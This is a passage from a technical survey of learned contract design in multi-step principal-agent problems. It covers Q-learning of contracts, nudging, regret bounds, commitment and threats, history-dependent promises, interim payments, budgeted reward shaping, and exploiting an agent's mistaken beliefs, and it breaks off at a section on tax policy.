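For correlated equilibria, most of the apparent gain disappears when the solver replaces the block, and in 48% of problems the principal would have done better by offering nothing. A short local search starting from the generator's contracts raised the gains under the solver to 0.29 and 0.52, so much better contracts were available nearby. Thoma and colleagues suggest that the generator may have been exploiting the block's errors, since training rewards any contract for which the block predicts a good response, whether or not the prediction is correct. They propose continuing to train the block on the games the generator produces, to make it more accurate on the generator's contracts.

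## Reinforcement learning of contracts in multi-step tasks

When a task takes several steps, the contract for one step also affects behaviour at the others. An agent may turn down well-paid work now if it leads to a stage where the pay is poor, or accept a low payment because success opens up better-paid work later. The agents in this section plan ahead and best-respond to all of the principal's contracts together, but they treat those contracts as fixed and do not try to influence how the principal learns.

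### A contract in every state

Ivanov and colleagues call their model a hidden-action principal-agent MDP. Each state contains a contract problem. Both players see the current state, and the agent sees the contract before it acts. The outcome determines the payment and, together with the current state, the probability of each next state. Each player maximises its own total discounted payoff. The main results are for tasks that end after a fixed number of steps.

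A two-step project, adapted from an example in the paper, shows how the steps interact. At each step the agent can make an effort, which costs it 0.8, or do nothing, which costs it nothing. The step succeeds with probability 0.9 if the agent makes an effort and 0.1 if it doesn't. Success at the first step earns the principal 14/9, or about 1.56, and leads to a second step where success earns the same amount. Failure at the first step leads to a second step where success earns the principal nothing. There is no discounting.

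This is easiest to solve by starting at the end. After an initial success, a payment of t for a further success induces effort if 0.9t − 0.8 ≥ 0.1t, so the principal has to pay 1. On average, the principal then earns 0.5 and the agent keeps 0.1 after its cost. In the dead end, the principal offers nothing. At the start, success takes the agent to a state worth 0.1 to it, so a payment of 0.9 is enough to induce effort. The principal expects to earn 1.04 from the whole project. The 0.1 that limited liability leaves the agent at the end is therefore also part of its reward for succeeding at the start.

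### Solving two ordinary problems in turn

This calculation requires a full model of the task. Ivanov and colleagues' algorithm reaches the same answer in a way that a learner can imitate. It fixes one player's policy, which leaves the other with an ordinary MDP that any standard method can solve. When the principal's policy is fixed, the agent's states include the contract on offer and its rewards include the payment. When the agent's policy is fixed, the principal's actions are the contracts, and the agent's reactions are part of how the environment behaves.

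The algorithm alternates between them:

1. Start with any policy for the principal, such as never paying anything.
2. Solve the agent's problem. This gives the agent's best response in every state to every contract the principal might offer there, assuming that later contracts follow the principal's current policy.
3. Solve the principal's problem against those responses.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the principal's policy stops changing.

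In the two-step project, the payments for success change as follows.

| | Payment at the start | Payment after a success | Payment in the dead end | Principal's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 |
| After one iteration | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.95 |
| After two iterations | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 1.04 |

The contract for the final step is correct after one iteration, because there are no later contracts for the agent to misjudge. The payment at the start is still too high, because the agent responds there as if the principal will pay nothing later. In the next iteration, the agent takes the later payment into account, and the principal can lower the initial payment to 0.9.

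The same thing happens in longer tasks. After i iterations, the contracts for the last i steps are correct, and each further iteration corrects the contracts one step earlier. If the steps run from 0 to T, the algorithm reaches a subgame-perfect equilibrium in at most T + 1 iterations. The algorithm performs backward induction implicitly. It updates every state in every iteration and doesn't require knowledge of which states come last, so it can also work by trial and error.

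The proof depends on the agent seeing each contract before it acts and having a response to any contract, not just the one it expects. Because the equilibrium is subgame-perfect, the algorithm does not search for gains from commitment.

The guarantee also depends on the task ending. Ivanov and colleagues constructed an endless two-state task in which the algorithm keeps making and withdrawing the same offer. The principal earns 1.5 whenever the state changes, which is likely only if the agent makes an effort. The discount factor is 0.9. Starting from no payments, the principal calculates that 1.25 is enough to get the agent to leave state 1. But the agent sometimes collects this payment by luck, without any effort, so once it expects the offer every time, state 1 becomes more attractive and the agent is less willing to leave. The principal would now have to pay 1.652, more than it earns from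 the change, so it withdraws the offer. The agent's expectations then return to where they began, and the cycle repeats.

If the principal can see actions and pay for them directly, neither the cycle nor the long chain of corrections arises. The principal pays the agent exactly what the agent gives up by doing what the principal wants. The agent is no better off than it would be without a principal, so later contracts don't affect its earlier choices. If the algorithm starts with no payments, it finishes in one iteration, even when the task never ends.

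### Learning the values

Ivanov and colleagues use Q-learning to solve both problems when the task has no known model. After each step, Q-learning moves its estimate of an action's value towards the reward just received plus the estimated value of what comes next. In large tasks, a neural network called a deep Q-network stores the estimates.

The agent's values are hard to learn because they depend on the contract, and there are infinitely many contracts. Ivanov and colleagues therefore split each value into two parts. The first is the average payment under the current contract, which is easy to calculate from the outcome probabilities. The second is all future payoffs minus the cost of the action. They call this second part the truncated Q-function, written here as Q̄(s, a) for action a in state s. It does not depend on the current contract, so the agent has to learn only one number for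 each state and action. At the start of the two-step project, Q̄ is −0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = −0.71 for effort and 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 for doing nothing.

The principal also learns a value for each state and action, which is the most it can earn from that state onwards if it gets the agent to take that action now. The principal recommends the action with the highest value, and a linear program finds the cheapest contract that makes the agent willing to take it. This is the program for a one-step contract, with Q̄ in place of the negative of the cost. In the example, the condition for effort is 0.9t − 0.71 ≥ 0.1t + 0.01, which again gives a payment of 0.9. The principal's network only has to compare a few actions, so it doesn't need to represent the jumps in payoff that Wang and colleagues designed their network to represent.

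The linear program needs the outcome probabilities. If the principal does not know them, it can train another network to predict outcomes from the state and the action. Ivanov and colleagues tried this in their single-agent experiments, where the probabilities were the same in every state, and found that it did not change the results.

### Errors and nudging

The cheapest contract leaves the agent indifferent between the recommended action and another one, so even a tiny error in Q̄ can make the agent choose the other. For example, if the principal pays 0.9 at the start of the project but has slightly overestimated how attractive effort is to the agent, the agent does nothing and the principal's expected payoff falls from 1.04 to about 0.12.

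As a remedy, Ivanov and colleagues propose nudging, a small extra payment that makes the agent strictly prefer the recommended action. If every estimate of the agent's values is within E of the truth, a comparison between two actions can be wrong by at most 2E, so the principal adds a margin of 2E to the condition in the linear program. With E = 0.01, the principal pays 0.925 instead of 0.9 at the start of the project, and its payoff falls only to about 1.02.

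Nudging makes it possible to bound the total loss. Let εₜ be the largest error that learning introduces into the agent's values at step t, and δₜ the same for the principal's values. Errors at later steps feed into the estimates for earlier ones, so the agent's accumulated error at step t is

Eₜ = εₜ + γεₜ₊₁ + γ²εₜ₊₂ + …

The principal's accumulated error at the start, D₀, is the same kind of sum over the δₜ. With nudging, the principal's payoff is below the optimum by at most

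2D₀ + (2/d) · (E₀ + γE₁ + γ²E₂ + …).

The number d measures how clearly outcomes reveal actions. Each action has an outcome that best distinguishes it from the others, and its margin is how much more likely that outcome is under that action than under any other. The smallest margin across all actions is d, which is 0.8 in the two-step project. If d is small, the principal has to add a large payment to give the agent a small preference for an action.

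The bound grows quickly with the length of the task. With ten steps, no discounting, the same error ε at each step and d = 0.8, the agent's errors alone contribute about 138ε. If the error is only 0.01 per step, the principal could therefore lose almost 1.4. Without nudging there is no useful guarantee, because the principal could lose its entire payoff and still have to make payments.

The bound also requires every action to have an outcome that it makes more likely than any other action does. Having at least as many outcomes as actions does not guarantee this, although Ivanov and colleagues assume it does. For example, an action has no such outcome if its outcome probabilities are the average of two other actions' probabilities.

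### Random project trees

In practice, errors did much less damage than the bound allows. Ivanov and colleagues simulated ten-stage projects, each structured as a complete binary tree with 1,023 states. In every state, the agent chooses high effort, which produces a good outcome with probability 0.9, or low effort, which does so with probability 0.1. The outcome determines which branch comes next. Low effort is free, and a bad outcome is worth nothing. They drew the cost of high effort and the value of a good outcome at random for each state, with the value higher than the cost on average. In equilibrium, the principal pays for high effort in about 60% of states.

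They trained a network for each player and updated both together instead of fully solving one player's problem before turning to the other's. They ran five trials on each of three randomly generated trees. Throughout training, they tested the principal's contracts on an agent that calculates its exact best response, and compared the results with the true equilibrium, which they found using dynamic programming.

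Without any nudging, the principal's payoff ended up within 1 to 2% of its equilibrium value, although the principal recommended the equilibrium action in only about 90% of states. Ivanov and colleagues suggest that most of the errors are in states that the project rarely reaches or where the choice hardly matters. The shape of the tree supports this, since half of the states are in the last layer and any one project passes through only one of them. The agent's payoff deviated from equilibrium by similar absolute amounts, in either direction.

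These trees are easy in that each state has only two actions and two outcomes, and the outcome matches the agent's effort nine times out of ten. The experiment therefore tests whether the method can handle many states, but not whether it can handle contracts with many outcomes.

### Several agents and the Coin Game

Ivanov and colleagues also extended the method to a principal that wants several agents to cooperate. The principal offers each agent a contract whose payments depend on what all the agents do. In this version, the principal sees every action. The new difficulty is that the agents may settle into any of several equilibria, including bad ones.

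The prisoner's dilemma illustrates the problem. Two players each earn 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 4 and the other earns nothing. A principal could pay each player 1 when both cooperate, which makes cooperation an equilibrium. However, if each expects the other to defect, both will still defect. The principal can prevent this by also promising 2 to a player who cooperates alone. Cooperating is then at least as good as defecting, whatever the other player does. The extra promise costs nothing in equilibrium, because nobody cooperates alone.

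In a multi-step task, the exact version of this scheme would have to account for everything the other agents might do in every future state. Ivanov and colleagues use an approximation in which each agent either follows all of the principal's recommendations or ignores them all. At the start of each training episode, they randomly choose which agents will follow. The principal learns how much each agent could earn by acting selfishly, and pays an agent that follows a recommendation the amount it gives up by doing so.

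They tested this on the Coin Game, a standard test of cooperation between learning agents. A red player and a blue player move around a 7 by 7 grid for 50 steps and collect red and blue coins. A player earns 1 for a coin of its own colour and 0.2 for one of the other colour. Taking the other player's coin therefore earns a player a little but wastes most of the coin's value, and players that learn independently do it anyway. The principal aims to maximise the players' total earnings, or welfare, and gives payments a tenth of the weight of welfare.

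By the end of training, welfare matched that of fully cooperative players, and the payments were just above 30% of welfare. Ivanov and colleagues then froze the principal's policy and trained new, selfish players from scratch. Welfare and payments stayed close to their training levels, and the new players followed the recommendations in about 80 to 90% of the states in an average episode. On average, a player earned about as much with its own learned policy as it would have by following the recommendations, whether or not the other player followed its recommendations.

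For comparison, Ivanov and colleagues tested a simpler scheme that pays each player a constant share of what the other earns. They adapted it from Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in which one player proposes a rule for redistributing rewards and the others accept or reject it. When the share was set so that both schemes paid out the same total, the constant share achieved much lower welfare. It pays a player for every coin the other collects, including coins the player had no chance of taking, which leaves too little for the states where the temptation is strong. The comparison does not show how the original method would have performed, because Ivanov and colleagues left out the payment conditions it relies on, which people write by hand for each game.

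On a smaller version of the game (a 3 by 3 grid and 20 steps), the learned contracts at first did no better than the constant share. During training, payments of about 30% of welfare had again seemed to be enough. But newly trained players, used to test the contracts, found policies that earned them 5 to 10% more than following the recommendations, and welfare fell short of the optimum. Ivanov and colleagues attribute this to their assumption that players follow either every recommendation or none. When they added a nudge worth 10% of welfare, welfare reached the optimum and the share of recommendations followed rose from about 80% to about 90%. Increasing the constant share by the same amount still left welfare below the optimum.

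### What the training assumes

During training, the principal has information that a real agent might not want to reveal. The linear program uses the agent's own value estimates, and in the tree experiments the simulated agent takes whatever action the principal recommends while both networks learn. Ivanov and colleagues suggest that Wang and colleagues' discontinuous network could remove the need for the agent's values by learning the principal's payoff directly from contracts and results, but they did not test this.

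The selfish players in the Coin Game start learning only after the principal has finished training. They can ignore its recommendations but cannot change the contracts it offers. The experiments therefore do not test whether an agent could get better contracts by behaving badly while the principal is still learning.

### Contract policies as bandit arms

Ivanov and colleagues judge the principal only by its final contracts, not by its losses while learning. At about the same time, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied a nearly identical model in *Contractual Reinforcement Learning*, but aimed to keep those losses low. The paper proves bounds on regret and contains no experiments.

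In this model, the principal goes through many episodes of the same task, each with a new agent, such as a content creator on a large platform. The outcome of each step is the next state, so a payment depends on the current state and the next one. The agent knows its own costs and the transition probabilities, sees the principal's contracts for the whole episode, and plans its best response to them.

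After making each payment, the principal finds out which action the agent took. Wu and colleagues give the example of a platform that asks creators how long they spent on their work. The creators have no reason to lie, because they have already been paid. This holds only if each creator takes part once, since the principal uses the answers to set later contracts.

If the principal knows the whole model, Wu and colleagues' dynamic program computes contracts in polynomial time. It works backwards from the last step, solving a linear program to find the cheapest payment that induces each action in each state. Ivanov and colleagues' algorithm performs this backward induction implicitly. Wu and colleagues describe the resulting contracts as optimal for a principal that commits to them in advance, but choosing the best contract for each state separately can miss gains from commitment.

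Wu and colleagues treat the principal's learning problem as a bandit problem, starting with one-step tasks. Each arm is an action that the principal could induce, and the arm's value is the reward from the action minus the least payment that induces it. The principal uses a UCB rule to choose an action, then offers a contract with a safety margin. As with nudging, the cost of the margin depends on how clearly outcomes reveal actions.

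To find the smallest payment that induces an action, the principal also has to know how likely each outcome is under the alternatives. It therefore sometimes has to induce unprofitable actions to learn their outcomes. Over N rounds, Wu and colleagues' general algorithm uses about N^(2/3) rounds to induce every action, which gives estimates of the outcome probabilities to within about N^(−1/3). It then uses these estimates to work out the differences in cost between actions, and offers a nearly optimal contract in the remaining rounds. The total regret is of order N^(2/3). For each action, the principal must know from the outset a contract that induces it, though that contract need not be cheap.

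A principal that knows the agent's costs can learn about unprofitable actions with less regret. It searches for contracts at which the agent is about to switch actions. There, the difference in average payment between the two actions equals the difference in their costs. This gives a linear equation for the unknown difference in outcome probabilities, and several such equations are enough to determine it. Because a binary search finds each switching point quickly, the regret falls to order √N. The method doesn't work if the costs are unknown, since doubling both the cost difference and the probability difference would leave every switching point unchanged.

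Both rates are much better than the exact rate for unrestricted contracts with many outcomes, but they apply to an easier problem, since the exact rate covers a random mix of agent types and a principal that never sees their actions.

For tasks with several steps, the principal could treat each of the agent's policies as one arm, and the N^(2/3) rate would still apply. But the number of policies grows exponentially. With five states, three actions and three steps, there are 3¹⁵, or about 14 million. Wu and colleagues therefore give a separate algorithm for when the principal knows the agent's costs. It starts by locating the switching points one step at a time. While it varies the payments for one step, it keeps those for later steps fixed, so the agent's later behaviour doesn't change. It also uses large payments to steer the agent into states it would otherwise rarely visit.

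After this phase, the principal calculates a new set of contracts for every episode, with a bonus for actions it knows little about and a safety margin on the payments. There are two versions of this calculation. Both achieve regret of order √N, but each has a drawback. One optimises the entire policy at once and has no efficient algorithm. The other works backwards step by step and is fast, but its regret bound contains a factor of λ^(1−H), where H is the number of steps and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. If λ is ½ and there are ten steps, this factor is 512. Wu and colleagues leave open whether any method can avoid both drawbacks.

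| | Ivanov and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Good contracts by the end of training | Low total losses while learning |
| Agent during learning | Simulated alongside the principal | New in each episode, with full knowledge of the task |
| What the principal can use | The agent's value estimates | The agent's actions, after payment, and its costs for the √N rate |
| Guarantee | Equilibrium in T + 1 exact iterations, or a bounded loss with nudging | Regret of order N^(2/3) or √N |
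| Experiments | Trees with 1,023 states and the Coin Game | None |

### Additions in 2025 and 2026

*Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* (2025) restricts the principal to linear contracts. In each state, the principal offers a share of the reward to several agents of different types, and each agent decides whether to accept and how to act. The principal learns what to offer by policy gradients, adjusting its policy directly to raise its expected payoff. This approach removes the need for a linear program to set payments, but the principal can no longer pay a different share for each outcome.

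*Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (Helou, 2026) drops the requirement that the agent know its best response, and both sides learn as they go. The principal first estimates which payments will change the agent's behaviour, then uses them to steer it towards the highest total welfare. The welfare loss per episode shrinks towards zero, provided that the agent explores enough and keeps its own regret low. But the principal sees each action and pays for it directly, so there is no hidden action. When actions are observed and the agent best-responds, Ivanov and colleagues' algorithm needs only one iteration.

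An agent may also plan carefully but be wrong about where its actions lead. *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues, 2026) adapts Wu and colleagues' dynamic program to this case. Its linear program uses the true probabilities to calculate what a contract will cost the principal, and the agent's mistaken estimates to predict what the agent will do.

Learning contracts for groups of agents remains difficult. The contracts in the Coin Game require the principal to see every player's actions. The contract generator that Thoma and colleagues built in 2026 works with hidden actions, but only in single-step games. Neither method covers multi-step tasks in which a team's actions are hidden.

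## Commitment, memory and mistaken beliefs in multi-step contracts

The agents here again plan ahead and take the principal's contracts as given. The best contract for such agents depends on whether the principal can commit in advance, whether payments can depend on earlier steps, and what each side knows about the task. In most of this work, the principal knows the agent's costs and the outcome probabilities, so the hard part is choosing and computing the contracts.

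### A threat that saves money

The two-step project described earlier had a dead end, where success was worth nothing. In Ivanov and colleagues' original example, success at the second step is instead worth 14/9 to the principal even if the first step failed. The rest is the same. Effort costs the agent 0.8 and raises the chance of success from 0.1 to 0.9.

As before, a payment of 1 for success at the second step induces effort and leaves the principal 0.5 and the agent 0.1, but now this is also true after a failure at the first step. Since the agent expects 0.1 from the second step either way, its only reason to succeed at the first step is the payment for that step, so the principal has to pay 1 there too. These contracts form the subgame-perfect equilibrium.

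If the principal can commit to paying nothing after a failed first step, an agent that fails loses the 0.1 it would have earned later. A first payment of 0.9 is therefore enough.

| | Subgame-perfect contracts | With the threat |
|---|---|---|
| Payment for success at the start | 1 | 0.9 |
| Payment for success after a success | 1 | 1 |
| Payment for success after a failure | 1 | 0 |
| Principal's expected payoff | 1.00 | 1.06 |
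| Agent's expected payoff | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Ivanov and colleagues put the principal's payoff with the threat at 1.04, which leaves out the occasional lucky success after a failure.

The agent loses more than the principal gains, because an agent that makes the effort still fails one time in ten. The principal then has to carry out the threat and expects about 0.16 from the second step, although offering a payment of 1 would earn it 0.5. Subgame perfection rules out the threat for this reason. If the agent expects the principal to give in, a payment of 0.9 is not enough to get it to make the effort at the start, and the principal's payoff falls to about 0.57.

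Ivanov and colleagues prefer subgame-perfect contracts partly because mistakes do more damage when a contract relies on threats. An agent that is still exploring, or has slightly wrong value estimates, will sometimes skip the effort at the start. It then usually ends up in the state without pay, where both sides lose.

A principal that can commit has no reason to give up that ability. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) cites a general result that, in two-player games, a leader that can commit to a randomised strategy does at least as well as in any equilibrium of the simultaneous-move game. A principal that stops updating its policy cannot give in later, and the paper lists frozen network weights as a machine-learning counterpart of credible commitment.

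### Why threats are hard to learn

A reinforcement learner usually improves its choice in a state based on what happens from that state onwards. In the example, this leads the principal to pay 1 after a failure, since the failure has already happened. The benefit of paying nothing after a failure comes only at the start of the project, from the agent's response to the whole policy.

Gerstgrasser and Parkes (2022), in *Oracles & Followers*, prove that the problem can prevent a leader from learning its best policy. In a game they construct, neither tabular Q-learning nor policy gradients can learn that policy if the follower immediately best-responds to each version of the leader's policy. The difficulty is easiest to see in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. A leader that retaliates against defection can induce a follower to cooperate every time. Play then never reaches the state in which the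 leader would retaliate, so the leader gets no data that would reinforce the threat. In the constructed game, the visits to such states that do occur push the leader away from the best policy. Ivanov and colleagues point out that their training procedure, which alternates between the two players, has the same form. It converges, but to the subgame-perfect equilibrium.

Gerstgrasser and Parkes address this problem by including the follower's adaptation in each of the leader's training episodes. In the first part of an episode, the follower's algorithm queries the leader for the actions it would take in various situations, and the leader answers without receiving any reward. In the second part, the follower plays its best response and the leader collects its rewards. Because the leader's answers in the first part affect its reward in the second, the leader faces an ordinary learning problem,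 although one with incomplete observations.

The drawback is that episodes are long and most steps earn no reward. The leader must also act the same way when it is queried as it does in real play. In one test, adding a step counter to the leader's observations made learning fail. Gerstgrasser and Parkes note that several earlier systems, including one that designs tax policy, either stop training the followers too soon or reward the leader while the followers are still learning. Those systems are not guaranteed to reach a Stackelberg equilibrium.

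To shorten the episodes, Gerstgrasser and Parkes first train a single follower against many random leaders. It sees each leader's answers to a fixed set of questions and learns to best-respond to whatever answers it sees. They then train the leader against this follower, which no longer has to learn from scratch whenever the leader's policy changes. On 12 repeated two-player games of ten rounds each, the method came close to the theoretical optimum after about 50,000 steps. An earlier method that retrained the follower each time needed at least 500,000 steps, and on most of the harder games it was still far from the optimum after two million.

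They also tried a modified version of the video game *Space Invaders*, in which one player receives all the bullets and can sell them to the other. The seller earns 0.1 for a hit and the buyer earns 1, so both can gain from trade. When the seller was the leader, it learned to charge a price that gave it almost all the gains, and when the buyer was the leader, the buyer got almost all of them.

The shortcut relies on a few questions being enough to describe the leader's policy. Five were enough in the repeated games, where players remember only the last round. A principal with a different contract in each of a thousand states would have to answer far more.

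### Contracts with memory

In Ivanov and colleagues' example, the principal can carry out its threat with a fixed contract for each state, because the second state shows whether the first step succeeded. If both outcomes lead to the same state, the contract there has to depend on the history. In the simplest case, given in *Stochastic Principal-Agent Problems* (2023), a principal can punish an action only if its policy depends on what the agent did one step earlier.

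*Contracting With a Reinforcement Learning Agent by Playing Trick or Treat* (Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues, 2024) works through a task with two decisions. At the start, the agent can either do a job that costs it 1/4 and is worth 1 to the principal, or do nothing. Both choices lead to the same final state, where the agent can spend 1/2 to be certain of producing a result worth 2, or 1/8 to produce it half the time.

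Without memory, the principal must pay 3/4 to get the more reliable effort in the final state. The agent keeps 1/4 of this after its cost, and the principal keeps 5/4. The agent will get these terms whatever it does at the start, so the principal must also pay the full 1/4 for the first job. The principal's total payoff is 3/4 from the first job plus 5/4 from the final state, which is 2.

With memory, the principal pays nothing for the first job and offers the 3/4 at the end only to an agent that did the first job. The 1/4 that the agent keeps at the end now also covers the cost of the first job, and the principal earns 9/4. This again requires commitment. If the agent skipped the first job, the principal would still earn 5/4 by offering the usual payment in the final state. A principal restricted to subgame-perfect contracts would therefore make that offer, which is why Ivanov and colleagues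 do not need memory.

Good contracts are harder to compute when they must ignore the history. Bollini and colleagues prove that if contracts can depend only on the current state and step, even getting within some fixed percentage of the best ones is NP-hard. The proof uses vertex cover, the problem of finding the fewest points in a network that touch every link. Each link becomes a state from which the agent can move to either endpoint. Generous terms at an endpoint attract the agent there, but the same terms apply when it arrives by another route. The principal therefore has to choose a few endpoints that serve all the links. If contracts can also depend on the history, the principal can offer different terms for each route and compute a nearly optimal policy in polynomial time.

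### One number in place of the history

That result is surprising because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps. With five states and ten steps, there are nearly ten million sequences of states alone. But the agent cares only about the total payoff it can expect in the future, so the principal can replace the history with that one number. The idea goes back to *On Repeated Moral Hazard with Discounting* (Spear and Srivastava, 1987), which used the agent's expected future payoff as a state variable in an endlessly repeated contract problem.

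Bollini and colleagues call the number a promise. At each step, the principal's contract and recommended action depend only on the step, the state and the current promise. The next state determines the next promise. In their example, the promise is 1/4 if the agent does the first job and 0 if it doesn't. In the final state, the principal pays 3/4 for the good result if the promise is 1/4, and nothing if the promise is 0. A policy is honest if following the recommendations earns the agent what the principal promised. Bollini and colleagues prove that some honest policy of this kind is as good as any policy that uses the full history.

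To find one, the algorithm restricts promises to an evenly spaced grid and works backwards from the last step. For each state and promise, it estimates the most the principal could still earn while keeping the promise. It uses a linear program that chooses the recommended actions, the contracts and the next promises together. The program allows the principal to miss each promise by a small amount.

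The resulting policy earns at least the optimum if the agent follows the recommendations, but the agent might gain up to ε by ignoring them. Because the principal's payoff can jump, even a tiny ε could reduce it substantially. Replacing every payment p with (1 − √ε)p + √ε·r, where r is the principal's reward, fixes this. The change moves payments at every step of the task in the same safe direction that Zhu and colleagues identified for one-step contracts.

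After the change, the agent also receives a share √ε of what the principal used to keep. If the agent deviates for a gain of at most ε under the old terms, the deviation therefore lowers the principal's payoff by at most ε/√ε = √ε. The principal also gives up at most √ε per step by paying the share. Over H steps, the total loss is at most (H + 1)√ε, however the agent breaks ties. A larger share would make deviations less harmful but would also give more of the principal's payoff to the agent. Finally, the algorithm updates the recommended actions and promises to match the new payments.

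A polynomial-time algorithm can still be slow. To guarantee a loss of at most 0.1 over ten steps, ε has to be about 0.00008. If payments are at most 1, the grid then has almost 50 million possible promises for each state and step. Bollini and colleagues' contribution is a theorem about what is computable, with a worst-case guarantee. The theorem assumes the probabilities and costs are known, so a learning principal would have to estimate them first.

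### What an interim result is worth

A principal may be able to observe progress even when it cares only about the final outcome. Zhang and Fang (2026) study the value of observing this progress in *The Power of Information for Intermediate States in Contract Design*. In their model, the agent takes a hidden action that leads to an intermediate state, then another hidden action that leads to the outcome. They compare an ordinary contract, which pays only for outcomes, with two alternatives. A pay-halfway contract adds a payment for reaching certain intermediate states. A terminate-halfway contract ends the project in certain states, after which both sides get nothing.

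In one of their examples, a teacher earns 5 if a student's programming project succeeds. Early effort costs the student 1.8 and gives a 90% chance of passing a mid-term presentation, after which success is certain. A student who fails the presentation still has a 10% chance of success without further effort. If the teacher pays only for success, her best offer is about 2.22, which earns her 2.53. If she instead offers 2 for passing and 0.1 for success, she earns 2.66. Paying 2 for passing and nothing for success would earn her 2.75 if the student, who would then be indifferent, chose to make the effort. Paying for success is wasteful because it also rewards a student who made no early effort and got lucky.

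In another example, an employer earns 10 from a completed task. Early effort costs the worker 8 and almost guarantees a good interim review. The best ordinary contract earns the employer 1.2. Paying 8.2 for completion and ending the project after a bad review earns the employer about 1.78, but the employer would again rather not carry out the threat. After a bad review, the worker would still find it worthwhile to try, and the employer could expect to earn 1.08 by letting the project continue. In this example, a pay-halfway contract earns more without any threat. It pays about 8.08 for a good review and nothing for completion, and earns the employer 1.91.

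An intermediate state can reveal what the agent did earlier, or how promising the project now is. Zhang and Fang separate these two roles by studying special cases. The table shows the profit the principal can earn in the most favourable instances, as a multiple of the profit from the best ordinary contract, up to a constant. S is the number of intermediate states, N₁ the number of first actions and N₂ the number of second actions.

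| What the intermediate state reveals | Pay-halfway | Terminate-halfway |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that the outcome doesn't | No gain | No gain |
| Only the project's prospects | No gain | S × N₂ |
| The agent's first action, and the prospects | N₁ × N₂ | N₁ × N₂ |

An interim payment works only by rewarding the earlier action, so it doesn't help when the agent had no choice to make. Termination can still help, because it lets the principal set payments that suit the promising states and avoid losses in the others. But Zhang and Fang construct a case in which the pay-halfway contract earns more, because ending the project would give up a state that is still profitable. The multiples in the table come from instances built to make the gap as large as possible, with costs that grow exponentially from one action to the next, so the gains in the two worked examples are a better guide to ordinary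 cases.

### Visible actions and a limited budget

When the principal sees and pays for actions directly, the agent earns nothing extra that the principal could threaten to take away. Ivanov and colleagues show that in this case the subgame-perfect contracts are also a Stackelberg equilibrium. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a survey, reports a related result for a principal that covers the agent's costs whenever the agent follows a plan. Under certain conditions, if payments can depend on the history, the principal does equally well with and without commitment. If payments do not depend on the history, an agent that looks further ahead than the principal may depart from the plan early to change later plans. In the survey's example, both sides benefit from this.

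Some versions of the problem are hard even when the principal can see the agent's actions. In *Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs*, Ben-Porat, Mansour and colleagues (2024) consider a principal with a fixed budget, such as a navigation app that offers drivers coupons for trying less-used roads. The agent has its own rewards and chooses the policy. The principal can attach a bonus to any action in any state, but the bonuses it offers can't total more than the budget B. Unspent budget has no value to the principal.

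In a small example, the agent's favourite route is worth 8 to the agent and 2 to the principal. A second route is worth 7 to the agent and 3.5 to the principal, and a third is worth 6 and 5. With a budget of 1, the principal can make the agent indifferent between the first two routes and so raise its own payoff from 2 to 3.5. It would need a budget of 2 to get 5.

Finding the best bonuses is NP-hard. For example, suppose the task starts in a random one of many states, and in each state the principal can pay the agent a known amount to take a useful action. If the principal can't afford all of these actions, it has to find the most valuable set that fits the budget. This is the knapsack problem, a standard hard problem in computer science. Without a budget, the principal could consider each state separately.

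Ben-Porat and colleagues give approximation algorithms for two kinds of task, both still NP-hard to solve exactly. The first is a tree, where only one path leads to each state. They prove that the cheapest bonuses that induce any given policy leave the agent exactly as well off in every state as it would be without bonuses. The bonus needed to change the agent's action in one state therefore doesn't depend on the bonuses further down the tree. Their algorithm works up from the bottom of the tree, dividing the budget among the branches. It matches the best payoff possible with budget B by spending slightly more than B.

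The second kind of task has no randomness, and several paths may lead to the same state. The principal can get the agent to follow a policy exactly when that policy gives the agent at most B less reward than the agent's preferred policy. The algorithm keeps a list of the possible payoff pairs for the two sides, dropping any pair that is worse for one side and no better for the other. It rounds rewards to multiples of ε, so over H steps it may need up to Hε more budget and may fall short of the best payoff by up to Hε. In simulations of 10,000 random five-step tasks, it did better than this guarantee and came closer to the true optimum as ε shrank. The two sides' rewards were drawn at random and independently, so the tests don't show how well the method works when their interests systematically conflict.

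### An agent with the wrong model

So far the principal and the agent have agreed on the likely results of each action. Yılmaz and colleagues let the agent's beliefs be wrong, and find that the principal can profit from the mistake. Suppose effort costs the agent 0.8, and the agent believes that effort produces an outstanding result 50% of the time when the true rate is 10%. A promise of 1.6 for an outstanding result is then enough to induce effort, but the principal pays only 0.16 on average, so the agent loses 0.64 on average.

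The same pattern appeared in their simulations, averaged over 20 random tasks with five states, three actions and three steps. Mistaken agents expected to receive more than they did. The principal promised them larger total payments than it promised well-informed agents, but it actually paid them less and earned more.

To exploit or correct for such beliefs, the principal must first identify them. In Yılmaz and colleagues' method, the principal starts with a list of equally likely candidate models that the agent might hold. In every episode, it samples a model according to the current probabilities, computes the best contracts for an agent with that model, and observes the agent's actions. It then raises the probability of the models that would have led to those actions. The principal learns nothing about the agent's beliefs from the states that follow, since those states depend on how the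 task really works.

In the main experiments, the list contained 300 models, including the agent's own, and learning ran for 200 episodes. The principal identified the agent's model when episodes had three steps, but sometimes failed to when they had one, because the agent rarely or never visited some of the states that would have distinguished similar models. When the list left out the agent's model, the principal's estimate didn't settle, but the principal lost less if the list contained models close to the agent's.

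Some models that differed only slightly from the agent's led to large losses, while others that differed more did comparatively well, as one would expect from the jump in the principal's payoff. The loss figures need some care because Yılmaz and colleagues count any difference from the benchmark as a loss, including in episodes where the principal earned more.

The method has no guarantee, and it requires the principal to know the true probabilities and the agent's costs and to see every action. The agent doesn't revise its model over the 200 episodes, even though it keeps receiving less than it expects, so the experiments can't show how long the principal's advantage would last against an agent that learned.

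## Learned tax policy in simulated economies

An income tax works like a contract that one principal offers to many agents. The government sees what people earn but not what they could earn, so it cannot tell a less able worker from an able one who has chosen to do less. If it taxes high incomes heavily to help people on low ones, able workers may choose to earn less. The economist James Mirrlees analysed this hidden-type problem in the 1970s, and most later theory builds on his model.

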